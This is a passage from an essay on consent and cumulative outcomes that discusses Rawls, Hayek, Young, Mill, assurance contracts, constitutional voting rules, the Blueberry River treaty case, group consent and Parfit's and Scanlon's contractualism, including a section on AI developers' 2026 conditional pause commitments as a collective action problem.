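Rawls therefore agrees with Nozick that if the institutions are just and everyone follows the rules, whatever distribution results is just, and nobody has to consent to it separately. They disagree about entitlement, which the first and third premises rely on. Rawls thinks that what a person is entitled to transfer depends on just institutions, while Nozick thinks that institutions are just only if they respect what people are already entitled to.

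Rawls also complained that libertarians have no common public law, only "a network of private agreements". The blog post *The Later Rawls’s Critique of Libertarianism* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2012) accepts this criticism of Nozick but denies that it applies to every libertarian. It argues that a public system of law could develop without a state, through many separate courts, and that protection agencies could raise their prices slightly to pay for a basic income. The post doesn't claim that such a society is politically feasible. Funding a basic income this way would run into the same problem as the ferry companies, since an agency that raised its prices could lose customers to one that didn't.

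### Results that nobody intended

In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the results of a market can't be just or unjust, because only human conduct and the rules that govern it can be. Prices and incomes arise from the choices of millions of people who don't know one another's plans, so nobody decides who gets what. In his view, someone who does badly may be unlucky, but no one has treated her unjustly. Hayek admitted that many market results would be very unjust if somebody had chosen them deliberately. He also accepted that a government could guarantee everyone a minimum income outside the market.

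The political philosopher Iris Marion Young agreed that such results can arise without wrongdoing, but thought some of them are unjust anyway. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother of two who has to move because a developer has bought her building. Sandy can't afford anything near her job, so she puts her savings towards a car. When she finally finds a flat, the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she no longer has, and she faces homelessness. Everyone she dealt with followed the law and the usual practices.

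Young calls this *structural injustice*, in which many people's ordinary, accepted behaviour puts a whole group at constant risk of domination or deprivation while widening the opportunities of others. She thought that everyone who takes part in the process, including Sandy, shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, and that people with more power or privilege should generally do more. But she thought blaming individuals was usually the wrong response.

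Hayek's comparison with a drought works best when nobody can tell what the rules will lead to. Once voters know that their housing laws regularly leave some parents homeless, and can change them, keeping those laws is also a choice. Hayek would reply that voters still can't know which people will lose, and that a government can guarantee everyone's position only by directing what everyone does. This is a good reason not to promise each person a particular income, but a poor reason to reject a cap on rental deposits.

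### A town with one landlord

Suppose each of a town's thousand households owns its house. A singer who lives there gets rich from ticket sales and buys houses from neighbours who are moving away, always at a price they are glad to accept. Her family spends the rent on more houses, and after forty years it owns 700 of them. Nobody has lied to or threatened anyone. Dora, a nurse who grew up in the town, pays half her wages in rent, can't save enough to buy a house and is afraid to oppose the family's candidates for the council.

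| | Is the result unjust? | What should happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick (in 1974) | No, if the first owners held their houses justly and the proviso holds | People may help Dora voluntarily, but the town may not tax the family to help her |
| Cohen | Yes, because the family has too much power over people who never agreed to it | The town should limit what one family can hold |
| Rawls | Yes, if tenants no longer have fair opportunities or political influence | Taxes and other institutions should restore them |
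| Hayek | Only the rules can be unjust, for instance if the family got the council to ban new building | The town should repeal unjust rules, and may guarantee a minimum income |
| Young | Yes, if tenants as a group are at constant risk while others gain | Everyone involved, tenants included, should organise to change the housing system |

Nozick, Rawls and Hayek need not accuse the singer of wrongdoing, but they would disagree if the town voted to tax inherited houses and use the money to help tenants buy. Nozick, before he revised his views, would object that the tax takes what belongs to the family, and Rawls would reply that the family never owned that part free of tax. Hayek would ask whether the tax was a general rule that applied to everyone or an attempt to give tenants a particular share. He once described his differences with Rawls as more verbal than substantial. That seems to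 understate them, because Rawls would call general rules unjust if they let Dora's opportunities shrink.

Neither Young nor Hayek blames the singer, but they disagree about what Dora can ask of other people. Young thinks Dora can demand, as a matter of justice, that her neighbours help to change the system. Hayek thinks they may have good reasons to help her, but he denies that the market outcome is an injustice they should correct.

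Cohen and Rawls disagree about what the family owes its tenants after the tax. Rawls leaves people free to pursue their own aims within just institutions, so the family may charge whatever rent the law allows. Cohen argues that justice also applies to the choices people make within the rules, so a landlord who charges a struggling nurse the highest legal rent may be acting unjustly.

Better information would settle some of this disagreement. If a survey found that most tenants could easily buy a house or move, and that the family's candidates usually lost, Rawls and Young would have much less to object to. Nozick would care more about how the first thousand households came to own their land.

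## Agreeing in advance: conditional promises, shared rules and limits on the total

Dora's town would have had less to argue about if its thousand households had agreed, before the singer bought her first house, on how many houses one family could own. They would have decided on the total while they could still refuse it, and nobody would have had to guess from their separate sales whether they accepted it.

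### Mill on the nine-hour day

The philosopher John Stuart Mill explained in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) why people might need the law's help to reach such an agreement. Suppose factory workers would still earn as much, or nearly as much, if they all cut their day from ten hours to nine. They might all want the shorter day, but a man who left after nine hours while the others stayed for ten would lose a tenth of his wages, if anybody employed him at all.

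A general agreement to stop after nine hours would also be hard to keep. Suppose a ten-hour day pays 100, and a nine-hour day would pay the same if nearly everyone stopped then. A man who worked a tenth hour would earn about 111. If he valued the free hour at 5, stopping would be worth only 105 to him, so he would work the tenth hour. Mill expected many workers to reason like this, until the others had to follow and everyone again worked ten hours for 100.

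He concluded that a law limiting the working day could give workers what they wanted, because it would assure each worker that the rest would comply. He didn't recommend such a law, since nobody in Britain had demanded one. He would have preferred a shorter day to become the custom of the trade, with anyone free to work longer, but he doubted that this would last.

Mill's defence of the law applies only to people who prefer the whole arrangement. If nine hours paid 95, a man who valued his free hour at 2 would be worse off under the law, and it would overrule his judgement.

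### Promises that depend on other people's promises

Mill's workers were afraid of acting alone, and they were also tempted to let others make the sacrifice. The economist Alexander Tabarrok separates these problems with an example about a flood. A dike will save a plain if it reaches six feet, but a lower one is useless. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives one resident these payoffs:

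| When work starts | Others refuse, she refuses | Others refuse, she helps | Others help, she refuses | Others help, she helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once, whoever turns up | 0 | −100 | 950 | 900 |
| Once enough people have promised | 0 | 0 | 950 | 900 |
| Once everyone has promised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

With no promises, each resident does better by refusing, whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. An *assurance contract* is a promise that binds only if enough other people make it too. In the second row, it removes the danger of digging for nothing. That is enough to persuade people who would be ashamed to let their neighbours do the work, but a selfish resident still prefers 950 to 900. In the third row, that temptation disappears too, because a single refusal stops the work.

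A contract that needs everyone is fragile, though, because one person's mistake or grudge can leave the town without a dike. A resident who expects somebody else to refuse gains nothing by promising, so she may not go to the town hall. Her neighbours may stay at home because they expect her to refuse. With 25 residents, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, and the residents build the dike in only one of them.

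Someone who signs an assurance contract agrees to more than her own step, because she promises "I will do this if the rest of you do". Kahn's pledge test could have been an offer of this kind. In the invented version, the railway could have asked each of the thousand residents for $40, enough to cover its costs, with nobody paying unless everyone signed.

### Paying people whose promise fails

Tabarrok invented the *dominant assurance contract* to keep a conditional promise from failing because people expect too few others to sign. An entrepreneur offers to organise the project and, if too few people sign, to pay a bonus to everyone who did. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) has an example in which the entrepreneur asks ten people for $80 each to fund a project that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of them. Suppose the bonus is $5.

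| | All nine others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **She signs** | 100 − 80 = 20 | 5 |
| **She refuses** | 0 | 0 |

Signing is now the better choice whatever she expects the others to do. If she thinks they will refuse, she signs to collect the bonus. Since all ten reason this way, the project goes ahead and the entrepreneur never pays a bonus. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay every bank depositor in full, which can prevent the panic that would make the promise expensive to keep. The entrepreneur could charge almost $100 and keep nearly $200, but Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down towards $80.

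The laboratory evidence is encouraging, though much of it comes from the inventor and his co-authors. In *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas offered bonuses only to early contributors and found that this brought in early contributions and made fundraising succeed more often. Tabarrok presents these bonuses as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1954 that no decentralised pricing system could provide the right amount of public goods because people gain by understating what they would pay. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) claims only that the bonuses can produce some types of public goods.

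The contract is weaker if it doesn't require everyone to sign. If eight signatures out of ten are enough, a person who expects eight others to sign does better by refusing and getting the benefit without contributing. In Tabarrok's model exactly eight people still sign, but each of them would rather have been one of the two who didn't.

A more serious problem arises if the entrepreneur doesn't know what the project is worth to people. Suppose 101 people each value it at between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and nobody knows anyone else's figure. The most profitable contract then requires 51 signatures, and its terms lead people to sign if they value the project at $50 or more. This contract fails half the time, even if the project costs nothing.

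It also doesn't raise much money. Under Tabarrok's formula, the entrepreneur averages about $200 after bonuses on a project worth about $5,000 to the group. With 10,001 people, the project is worth about $500,000 and she can expect about $2,000. People will pay only for the chance that their own signature is decisive, and that chance shrinks as the group grows, as it did for Neeman's buyers. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much unless someone can identify many people who value the project above some minimum.

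### What the AI companies promised in 2026

Unlike people who build a dike once, companies that promise to hold back must keep doing so while their competitors look for a chance to get ahead. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, had promised since 2023 to hold back on its own if necessary. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up.

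Anthropic withdrew that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes three promises that depend on how competitors behave.

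| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
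| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second promise only loosely resembles an assurance contract, because Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, and none of them has signed anything in return. If two evenly matched companies both adopted this policy, both would have to contain the risk if each could see the other doing so, but if neither did, neither would have broken its promise. The dike had the same weakness when it needed everyone's promise. The table also omits the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change, a close race against at least one careless competitor. Anthropic promises no delay in that situation.

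In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that it judged reasonable itself. He also credited the earlier policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own frameworks and with shaping laws in California and New York. If he is right, a promise that didn't depend on other companies did some good by example, which counts against the view that such promises are pointless in a race. Anthropic revised the wording in April. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic.

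Pressure for a joint slowdown grew over the summer. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to pace development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up.

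He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether the company followed its stated practices. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, those countries' governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

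Evaluators don't slow anything down, but they could supply evidence about competitors that a company doesn't have to take on trust, which the February promises lacked. This would work only if every company in the race had evaluators, and so far two have promised to. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Altman's reply also did not endorse the other two steps.

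The second step faces Mill's difficulty, and the law may currently be an obstacle too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary actions that Anthropic has taken towards them.

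### Unanimous agreement on less than unanimous rules

A conditional promise has to name the step that people will take or avoid. Citizens can't do this for every decision their government will face, but they might agree on how to make those decisions. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists Buchanan and Tullock asked what rule a person would choose if she had to live under it. According to a primer on Buchanan by Essential Scholars, their answer was that people would agree unanimously on a constitution that lets them make later decisions without unanimity.

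Two costs determine the choice. *External costs* are what a person expects to lose through decisions that other people make against her interests. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must, since she can then refuse anything that would harm her. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, steeply near unanimity, because each of the last few people can hold out for a better deal. She should choose the required number of votes that minimizes the sum of the two costs. The figures here are invented and assume a group of 100.

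| Votes needed | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if external costs are three times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 25 | 60 | 5 | 65 | 185 |
| 51 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 105 |
| 67 | 15 | 25 | **40** | 70 |
| 90 | 4 | 50 | 54 | **62** |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

She would accept a two-thirds vote for ordinary business but would want 90 votes for decisions that could cost her three times as much, such as taking people's land. Simple majority has no special status in this theory. Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that unanimity would always be best if there were no decision costs. If only decision costs mattered, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule.

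A voter might agree in advance to be outvoted on some proposals if she expects to gain on average. In the example of the three voters, each gained 1 from two proposals and lost 3 from another. A voter who doesn't yet know which side she will be on therefore has a two-thirds chance of gaining 1 and a one-third chance of losing 3. On average she loses a third of a point per proposal, so she should reject majority rule for decisions like these. If the outvoted voter lost only 1, she would gain a third of a point on average and should accept it.

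Accepting a voting rule is only limited consent to the total outcome. People who accept the rule accept a risk, like someone who knowingly takes a 1% chance of injury a hundred times. They haven't agreed to any particular combination of results, and the rule doesn't require anyone to consider the combination. If the three voters misjudge the stakes and unanimously adopt majority rule when opponents lose 3, they will all end up worse off.

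If the constitution itself needs unanimous consent, people can hold out over that too. If a hundred people would each gain 10 from having a constitution, whoever signs last could demand most of the total gain of 1,000 in return for signing. Buchanan and Tullock can reply that it is harder to bargain for special treatment when you don't know which decisions are coming. This reply has some force, but it depends on people knowing little about their future interests. A landowner knows that he will still own land in ten years and that most voters won't, so he has a reason to refuse any constitution that lets a majority tax land.

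People can agree on a rule more easily when they know less about its results, but their agreement is then weaker evidence of what they think of those results. Mill had a related worry about contracts that last forever. He thought people judged their interests well from present experience, but much worse when they decided in advance and could not change their minds after experience had proved them wrong. He wanted the law to release people from such contracts if they could show good reason. A constitution that people can amend meets part of this objection, though an amendment may need more votes than they can get.

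Hume's objection that ancestors' consent can't bind later generations applies here too, and real founders have seldom been unanimous. The United States Constitution took effect among the ratifying states once nine of the thirteen had approved it, and the Massachusetts convention approved it by only 187 votes to 168.

### A treaty as a limit on the total

A fair voting rule can still let a long series of separate decisions use up something that people need. A limit on the total instead sets how much must be left. In *Yahey v. British Columbia*, a Canadian court enforced such a limit even though nobody had ever expressed it as a number.

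The ancestors of the Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous people in north-east British Columbia, joined Treaty 8 in 1900. According to the Centre for First Nations Governance's *Yahey v. British Columbia 2021 BCSC 1287*, the treaty promised that they could keep hunting, trapping and fishing throughout the territory, except on land that the government "took up" for settlement, mining, lumbering, trading or other purposes. Over the following decades, the province authorised many wells, roads, pipelines and logging sites. By the time Blueberry's claim went to trial, more than four fifths of the claimed area lay within 500 metres of an industrial disturbance.

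Blueberry had not consented to these steps. Canadian governments have to consult Indigenous peoples about decisions that may affect their treaty rights, but generally don't need their agreement. Consultation about one well at a time also gave Blueberry little chance to object to the total. Its ancestors had agreed to the treaty, which let the province take up land.

The province could therefore point to a clause that allowed each project, much as the operators could point to the woman's permission for each volt. In *Yahey v. British Columbia*, decided in June 2021, Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia held that the clause did not allow all the projects together. She found that the province had breached the treaty by "permitting the cumulative impacts of industrial development to meaningfully diminish" Blueberry's exercise of its rights. Hamilton and Ettinger (2021)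 note in *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard* that no court had previously held that the cumulative effects of many projects could breach a treaty.

Burke did not have to identify the permit that went too far. Terry, Fortier and colleagues (2021) explain in *B.C. Supreme Court rules that cumulative effects of industrial development infringed treaty* that the breach came from decades of policies and permitted projects rather than from any one of them. The defendant was the province, which had approved the whole series, so the court avoided the smallest-group problem that troubled Parfit. That problem would have been harder to avoid if the defendants had been a thousand unconnected landowners.

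The strictness of the limit depended on how Burke read the treaty. The province argued that it would breach the treaty only if Blueberry had no meaningful right left, which would have allowed the total to grow until almost nothing remained. Burke found that the treaty protected a way of life from forced interference. *Case Brief*, by Devlin and Eidse-Rempel, lists this among her key rulings. She also found that a significant reduction in Blueberry's ability to live that way was enough to breach the treaty.

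She left existing approvals in place. McCarthy Tétrault's *BC Supreme Court Rules Cumulative Effects of Industrial Development Infringe Treaty Rights* reports that she barred the province from authorising further activities that would unjustifiably infringe the treaty, but suspended the ban for six months, during which the two sides had to negotiate a way of managing cumulative effects. West Coast Environmental Law (2021), which had hoped the case would change how the province makes such decisions, described the existing approach as fragmented, unaccountable and unenforceable.

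The province did not appeal. In January 2023 it signed an agreement with Blueberry that created a $200 million fund to restore damaged land and, for the time being, limited new disturbance by the oil and gas industry in the claim area to 750 hectares a year. If each project disturbed 3 hectares, the limit would allow 250 a year, and the province would have to refuse the 251st although it did no more damage than the first. But an annual limit restricts only the rate of disturbance, not the total. Forty years at the maximum would add 30,000 hectares of disturbed land unless restoration kept pace.

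### Three ways to keep a marsh

We can use Odum's marshes to compare these arrangements. Suppose a hundred people each own one tract of a marsh, and the village needs at least 60 of those tracts for flood protection.

| | Conditional promise | Shared rule | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people agree to | "I'll keep my tract if at least 59 others keep theirs" | Draining a tract needs a two-thirds vote | Owners may drain no more than 40 tracts |
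| Who must agree | At least 60 owners | Ideally everyone who will live under the rule | Whoever has authority over the marsh, ideally with the owners' agreement |
| When | Before too many owners have drained their tracts | Before anyone knows which tracts will come to a vote | Before owners have drained 40 tracts |
| How they measure the total | By counting promises | They don't, since each vote concerns one tract | By counting drained tracts |

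No authority has to impose the promise, but every owner would rather be one of the 40 who didn't sign. The two-thirds rule doesn't depend on owners' restraint, but the village could follow it through a hundred votes and still lose the whole marsh. An enforced limit prevents that, although the owners then have to decide who gets to drain the 40 tracts.

To set the limit, somebody also has to know that 60 tracts are enough. The people who made Treaty 8 had no such figure, so a judge had to decide 121 years later whether too little land was left, after the province had permitted most of the damage. The province would have had an earlier warning if the treaty had included a figure, but nobody in 1900 could have known how much land a gas industry would use.

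## Group consent and hypothetical consent

The judge in the Blueberry River case had a treaty to interpret. Usually no earlier agreement covers the cumulative outcome, so anyone who wants to judge that outcome by consent has to find the consent elsewhere. Perhaps a workforce or a town can consent as a group, even if some of its members refuse. Or it may be enough that people would have agreed, or could not reasonably have refused, if someone had asked them.

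### Putting the outcome to a vote

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a group could consent by voting. Each voter scores every option and marks the ones she accepts, which must all score higher than the ones she doesn't. A voting rule then returns the options the group consents to, which may be all, some or none of those on the ballot. A later decision settles which of the returned options to carry out.

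Suppose ten roofers at one firm have to wear safety harnesses, which slow them down. They vote on five policies. Policy A keeps the harness rule and current pay. B, C and D each relax the rule further in return for more pay, and E abolishes it for the highest pay. Seven roofers care mostly about money, so they rank the policies E, D, C, B, A and accept all but A. The other three rank them in the opposite order and accept only A and B.

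| Policy | Roofers who accept it | Majority rule | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core | Approval-weighted core, then comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | no | no | no | no |
| B | 10 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D | 7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| E | 7 | yes | no | no | no |

The columns reflect three reasons for ruling out an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available. Majority rule uses only the first.

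The *disapproval veto core* protects minorities. Suppose s of the n voters all reject an option. They can block it if the share of options that every one of them ranks above it is greater than

1 − s/n.

To block a policy, the three cautious roofers therefore need to prefer more than 70% of the policies to it. They can block E because they prefer four of the five, or 80%, to it. They can't block D, since they prefer only 60% to it.

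The *approval-weighted veto core* divides the number of objectors by the number of people who accept the option, instead of by the number of voters. Three roofers object to D and seven accept it, which gives 3/7, or about 43%. That is more than the 40% of policies that the three don't rank above D, so they can block it. They can't block C, because they rank only 40% of the policies above it, which leaves 60%. All ten roofers accept B, so a rule that also compares the options keeps B and drops C.

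Dong and colleagues prove that this last combination always satisfies their versions of all three requirements. At least half the voters accept every option it returns, and a minority of 20 in a group of 100 can block up to a quarter of the options, however the others vote. But the economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that any rule that lets such a minority block more than a fifth will sometimes return nothing. The roofers could therefore vote and find they had consented to none of the policies, including the one already in force, and somebody would have to decide what happens in the meantime.

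They also tested the rules on data from surveys and simulations. One data set used 301 people's priorities for allocating kidneys to generate 60 elections among imaginary patients. In 37 of these elections, majority rule accepted at least one option that a minority was entitled to block. In all 60, the disapproval veto core accepted an option that most people rejected. The approval-weighted core did neither, as the proofs guarantee. The model assumes that people vote honestly, but under the last rule in the table, the seven roofers who want more pay could get C instead of B by pretending to reject B.

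The rules apply to one option at a time, so they can be applied to a cumulative outcome only if it is on the ballot. For example, the three voters who were all left worse off when their separate proposals passed would need the whole package to be one of the options.

### Consent assemblies

Most people don't have time to study every possible package. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving some decisions about personal data to *consent assemblies*, panels of randomly chosen people who study a question before deciding it for everyone. The proposal is modelled on citizens' assemblies, which governments have used for questions such as abortion in Ireland.

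A regulator or company would ask for permission to use data for a particular purpose. Organisers would choose assembly members who reflected the population's age, background and attitudes to privacy. The members would hear from companies and independent experts, discuss the request, and then accept it, reject it or attach conditions. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support, and calling a new assembly when the technology or the law changes.

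Kyi and colleagues invented two cases to illustrate how a citizens' assembly might decide on uses of data, and had an expert on such assemblies review them. In one, the assembly lets websites collect data to improve their design, but not to run experiments on their users. In the other, the assembly refuses to let a company train an AI model on old photographs that people had uploaded for other reasons. Because the cases are invented, they aren't evidence of what real members would decide.

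An assembly could help the shopper whose separate records revealed her pregnancy. No single company had asked her about combining those records. Because an assembly would decide about a purpose across many companies, it would be better placed than she was to consider what a data broker might learn from the combination. But a broker could still combine data collected for several purposes that different assemblies had approved.

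Kyi and colleagues cite a study of existing assemblies in which three quarters of the proposals had more than 90% support. That suggests a 75% requirement wouldn't usually block a decision, but it doesn't show that people outside the assemblies would agree, since they haven't spent days studying the question.

### Whether a group can consent for its members

Suppose the ten roofers use majority rule and the firm adopts D. The three who voted against it have not given anyone permission. If the decision binds them, it does so through the group's authority, not their consent. Dong and colleagues write that readers may replace "consent" with "approval" throughout without misunderstanding them. This strengthens the objection, because approving of something is different from permitting it.

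One reply is that some rights belong to groups. When a company's board votes to sell a building, the company consents to the sale even if one director objects, because the building belongs to the company. A First Nation can similarly consent to a project that affects rights it holds as a community. But a roofer's body belongs to her, so while her colleagues may be able to agree to a new pay scale for everyone, they can't give the firm permission to endanger her.

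This reply works less well when people share the danger. If all ten use one scaffold, it either has a guardrail or it doesn't. Giving the three a veto would leave the other seven with a policy they had refused. Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, argues on similar grounds that it can't always be wrong to treat people in ways they refuse. When an act affects several people, there may be no option they would all agree to, and if treating people in ways they refuse were always wrong, every option would then be wrong.

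The best reply is therefore that the outvoted roofers haven't consented, but the group may sometimes decide for them anyway. This may be because they accepted the voting rule in advance, or because the decision is unavoidable and the rule protects them from bearing too much of the burden. On this view, the conditions that Dong and colleagues study are conditions for using authority fairly.

An assembly could avoid the problem by recommending only defaults that individuals could change. Kyi and colleagues suggest this, and would also let people opt out. But opting out wouldn't remove someone from photographs her friends had uploaded. It helps least with data about several people at once, and such data is one of the main reasons Kyi and colleagues want collective decisions.

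### What people could accept or reject

Parfit himself proposes, on his reading of Kant, that it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to. Suppose rescuers at a collapsed building can save either one person's leg or a stranger's life. Parfit thinks the first person could rationally agree to lose her leg, because a stranger's life is worth caring about, though she could also rationally prefer to keep it. The stranger could not rationally agree to die to save someone else's leg. The rescuers should therefore save the stranger, whether or not the first person agrees, because that is the only choice both could rationally accept.

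Parfit holds that what someone could rationally accept depends on the reasons she would have if she knew the facts, not on what she happens to want. If people had reason to care only about their own interests, the first person could not rationally give up her leg, and both rescues would fail the test. Parfit also recognises that actual consent often matters. A rapist can't defend himself by claiming that his victim could rationally have agreed to sex, because she could not rationally have agreed to have sex against her will.

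The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon introduced a different test in a 1982 article, according to Politika's *Rightness as Justifiability*. Roughly, an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé, 2019) explains that people may object to a principle only because of what bears directly on individuals. In a simple case, we compare the strongest individual objection to the principle with the strongest individual objection to the alternative.

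Scanlon's test applies to principles, whereas the rescue example concerns a single act. The difference matters because, as Parfit points out, a woman could rationally be generous and accept a smaller share so that a stranger could have more, but she could not rationally choose a principle that gave all women smaller shares.

### Roofers who waive the harness rule

Suppose a city has a thousand roofers, and each can waive the harness rule for an extra $40 a week. Each roofer would pay $20 a week to avoid the added danger. Waivers speed up the work, so each one lowers the going rate, which reduces every roofer's earnings by 5 cents a week.

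| Roofers who waive the rule | Weekly change for a roofer who waives it | Weekly change for a roofer who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$19.95 | −$0.05 |
| 500 | −$5 | −$25 |
| 1,000 | −$30 | (nobody left) |

A roofer is $19.95 better off if she waives the rule, whatever the others do. Ben could rationally accept losing 5 cents so that Ada can gain almost $20. He might object on behalf of his colleagues, since her waiver costs the others $49.95 in all, but a test of how her act treats him doesn't obviously require him to do so. Every other roofer could accept Ada's waiver for the same reason, and each later one, until all thousand of them were $30 a week worse off.

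Under a test of principles, Ben evaluates a rule that lets any roofer waive the harness, so he has to consider a thousand waivers instead of one. He could not rationally choose that rule over one that allowed no waivers. The same comparison gives him a reasonable objection to the rule under Scanlon's test.

Parfit thinks the question "What if everyone did that?" works best when many people can act in the same way and the burdens fall on them fairly evenly. He considers Kant's version much more successful in such cases than judging each act by its own results, the approach he favoured in his 1988 draft.

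The question can fail if a person asks it only about himself. The owner of a roofing firm could choose a world in which every owner accepted waivers, because he would never have to climb a roof without a harness. Parfit makes the same point about men who treat women as inferior. He therefore prefers to ask which principles everyone could rationally choose if each person imagined choosing for everybody.

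Suppose that ten of the thousand roofers are specialists who don't mind the danger, and firms would pay them $60 for a waiver. If everyone waived the rule, each specialist would gain $10 and each of the other 990 would lose $30. Parfit would say that a specialist could rationally choose a ban, because it would spare the others a total of $29,700 a week. Even if the specialist cared only a thousandth as much about a stranger's dollar as about his own, that would count for $29.70, more than the $10 he would give up. On Scanlon's test, the specialist's $10 objection to the ban is weaker than any one ordinary roofer's $30 objection to allowing waivers.

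These figures leave out firms and customers, whose objections would count too. They also do not settle whether to ban waivers at a firm whose roofers do not affect pay elsewhere. A ban there would need a justification other than harm to other roofers.

### Dworkin's objection

In 1973 the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls's similar use of imaginary agreements. He argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weaker kind. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. His willingness to sell on Monday would not justify forcing him to sell it at that price on Wednesday.

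This objection succeeds if hypothetical consent is supposed to do what actual consent does. The roofers' imagined choice of a ban doesn't release anyone from a duty or commit anyone to anything. The person who loses her leg in the collapsed building didn't agree to give it up, even if the rescuers were right to let her lose it, and we should not tell her afterwards that she did.

A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient because she would have wanted it has something closer to consent. He relies on evidence about her own wishes. If her family said that she had always refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, he would have reason not to give her one, even if he thought she could rationally have accepted it. What a person would choose can therefore differ from what she could rationally choose, and only a standard based on what she would choose respects choices that other people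 think unwise.

Parfit and Scanlon can reply that they use imagined agreement to work out what people can justify to one another, not to prove that anyone made a contract. Dworkin allowed that the reasons someone would have agreed to a rule may also be reasons to apply it to her. But then the imagined agreement might seem unnecessary. If waivers are wrong because they cost each roofer $30 a week, it adds little to say that the roofers could reject them for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism has a section on whether the theory is circular or redundant.

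Parfit answers that we must not rely on our beliefs about what is wrong when we decide what people could rationally choose. The test's results can then conflict with those beliefs instead of just repeating them. Many people, for example, think it worse to kill one person as a means of saving five than to let her die as a side effect of saving them. But if she could rationally accept dying as a side effect, she could also rationally accept being killed as a means, since she would die either way.

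Requiring that everyone could accept a principle also affects which reasons count. If only totals mattered, small savings for a million customers could justify ruining one roofer. Under this requirement, the rule has to be justified to that roofer, which means explaining why she should bear so much. This answers the charge that the test is redundant, but it doesn't answer Dworkin's point about consent, since the roofer still hasn't agreed.

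Scanlon has become less sure of his theory. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he still calls it an appealing idea that morality depends on whether we can justify our actions to others, but he says that developing a specific moral theory from that idea may well have been a mistake.

### Burdens spread over many people

Scanlon's test compares individual objections, but it can capture thinly spread harms when it is applied to principles rather than single acts and the same people bear the burden repeatedly. Ada's waiver costs nobody else more than 5 cents, so no single objection to it is nearly as strong as her reason for wanting it. But if the other 999 roofers may do the same, their waivers cost Ben $49.95 a week, which gives him a serious objection of his own.

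A test of hypothetical consent that compares objections one by one doesn't help when each objection is smaller than the strongest one on the other side. Suppose firms would pay the ten specialists $100 for a waiver, and the law can't treat them differently from other roofers. If everyone waived the rule, each specialist would gain $50 a week, while each of the other 990 roofers would still lose $30. The strongest individual objection to a ban on waivers would then be a specialist's, so ten people could reject a ban that would cost them $500 a week in total and save the others $29,700.

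Parfit (2017) makes the same point with a choice between giving one person twenty more years of life and giving a thousand others five more years each. He argues that the thousand could reasonably reject a principle that favoured the one. In *Improving Scanlon's contractualism* (2021), published after his death, he proposes that people should be able to appeal to how many others share their burden.

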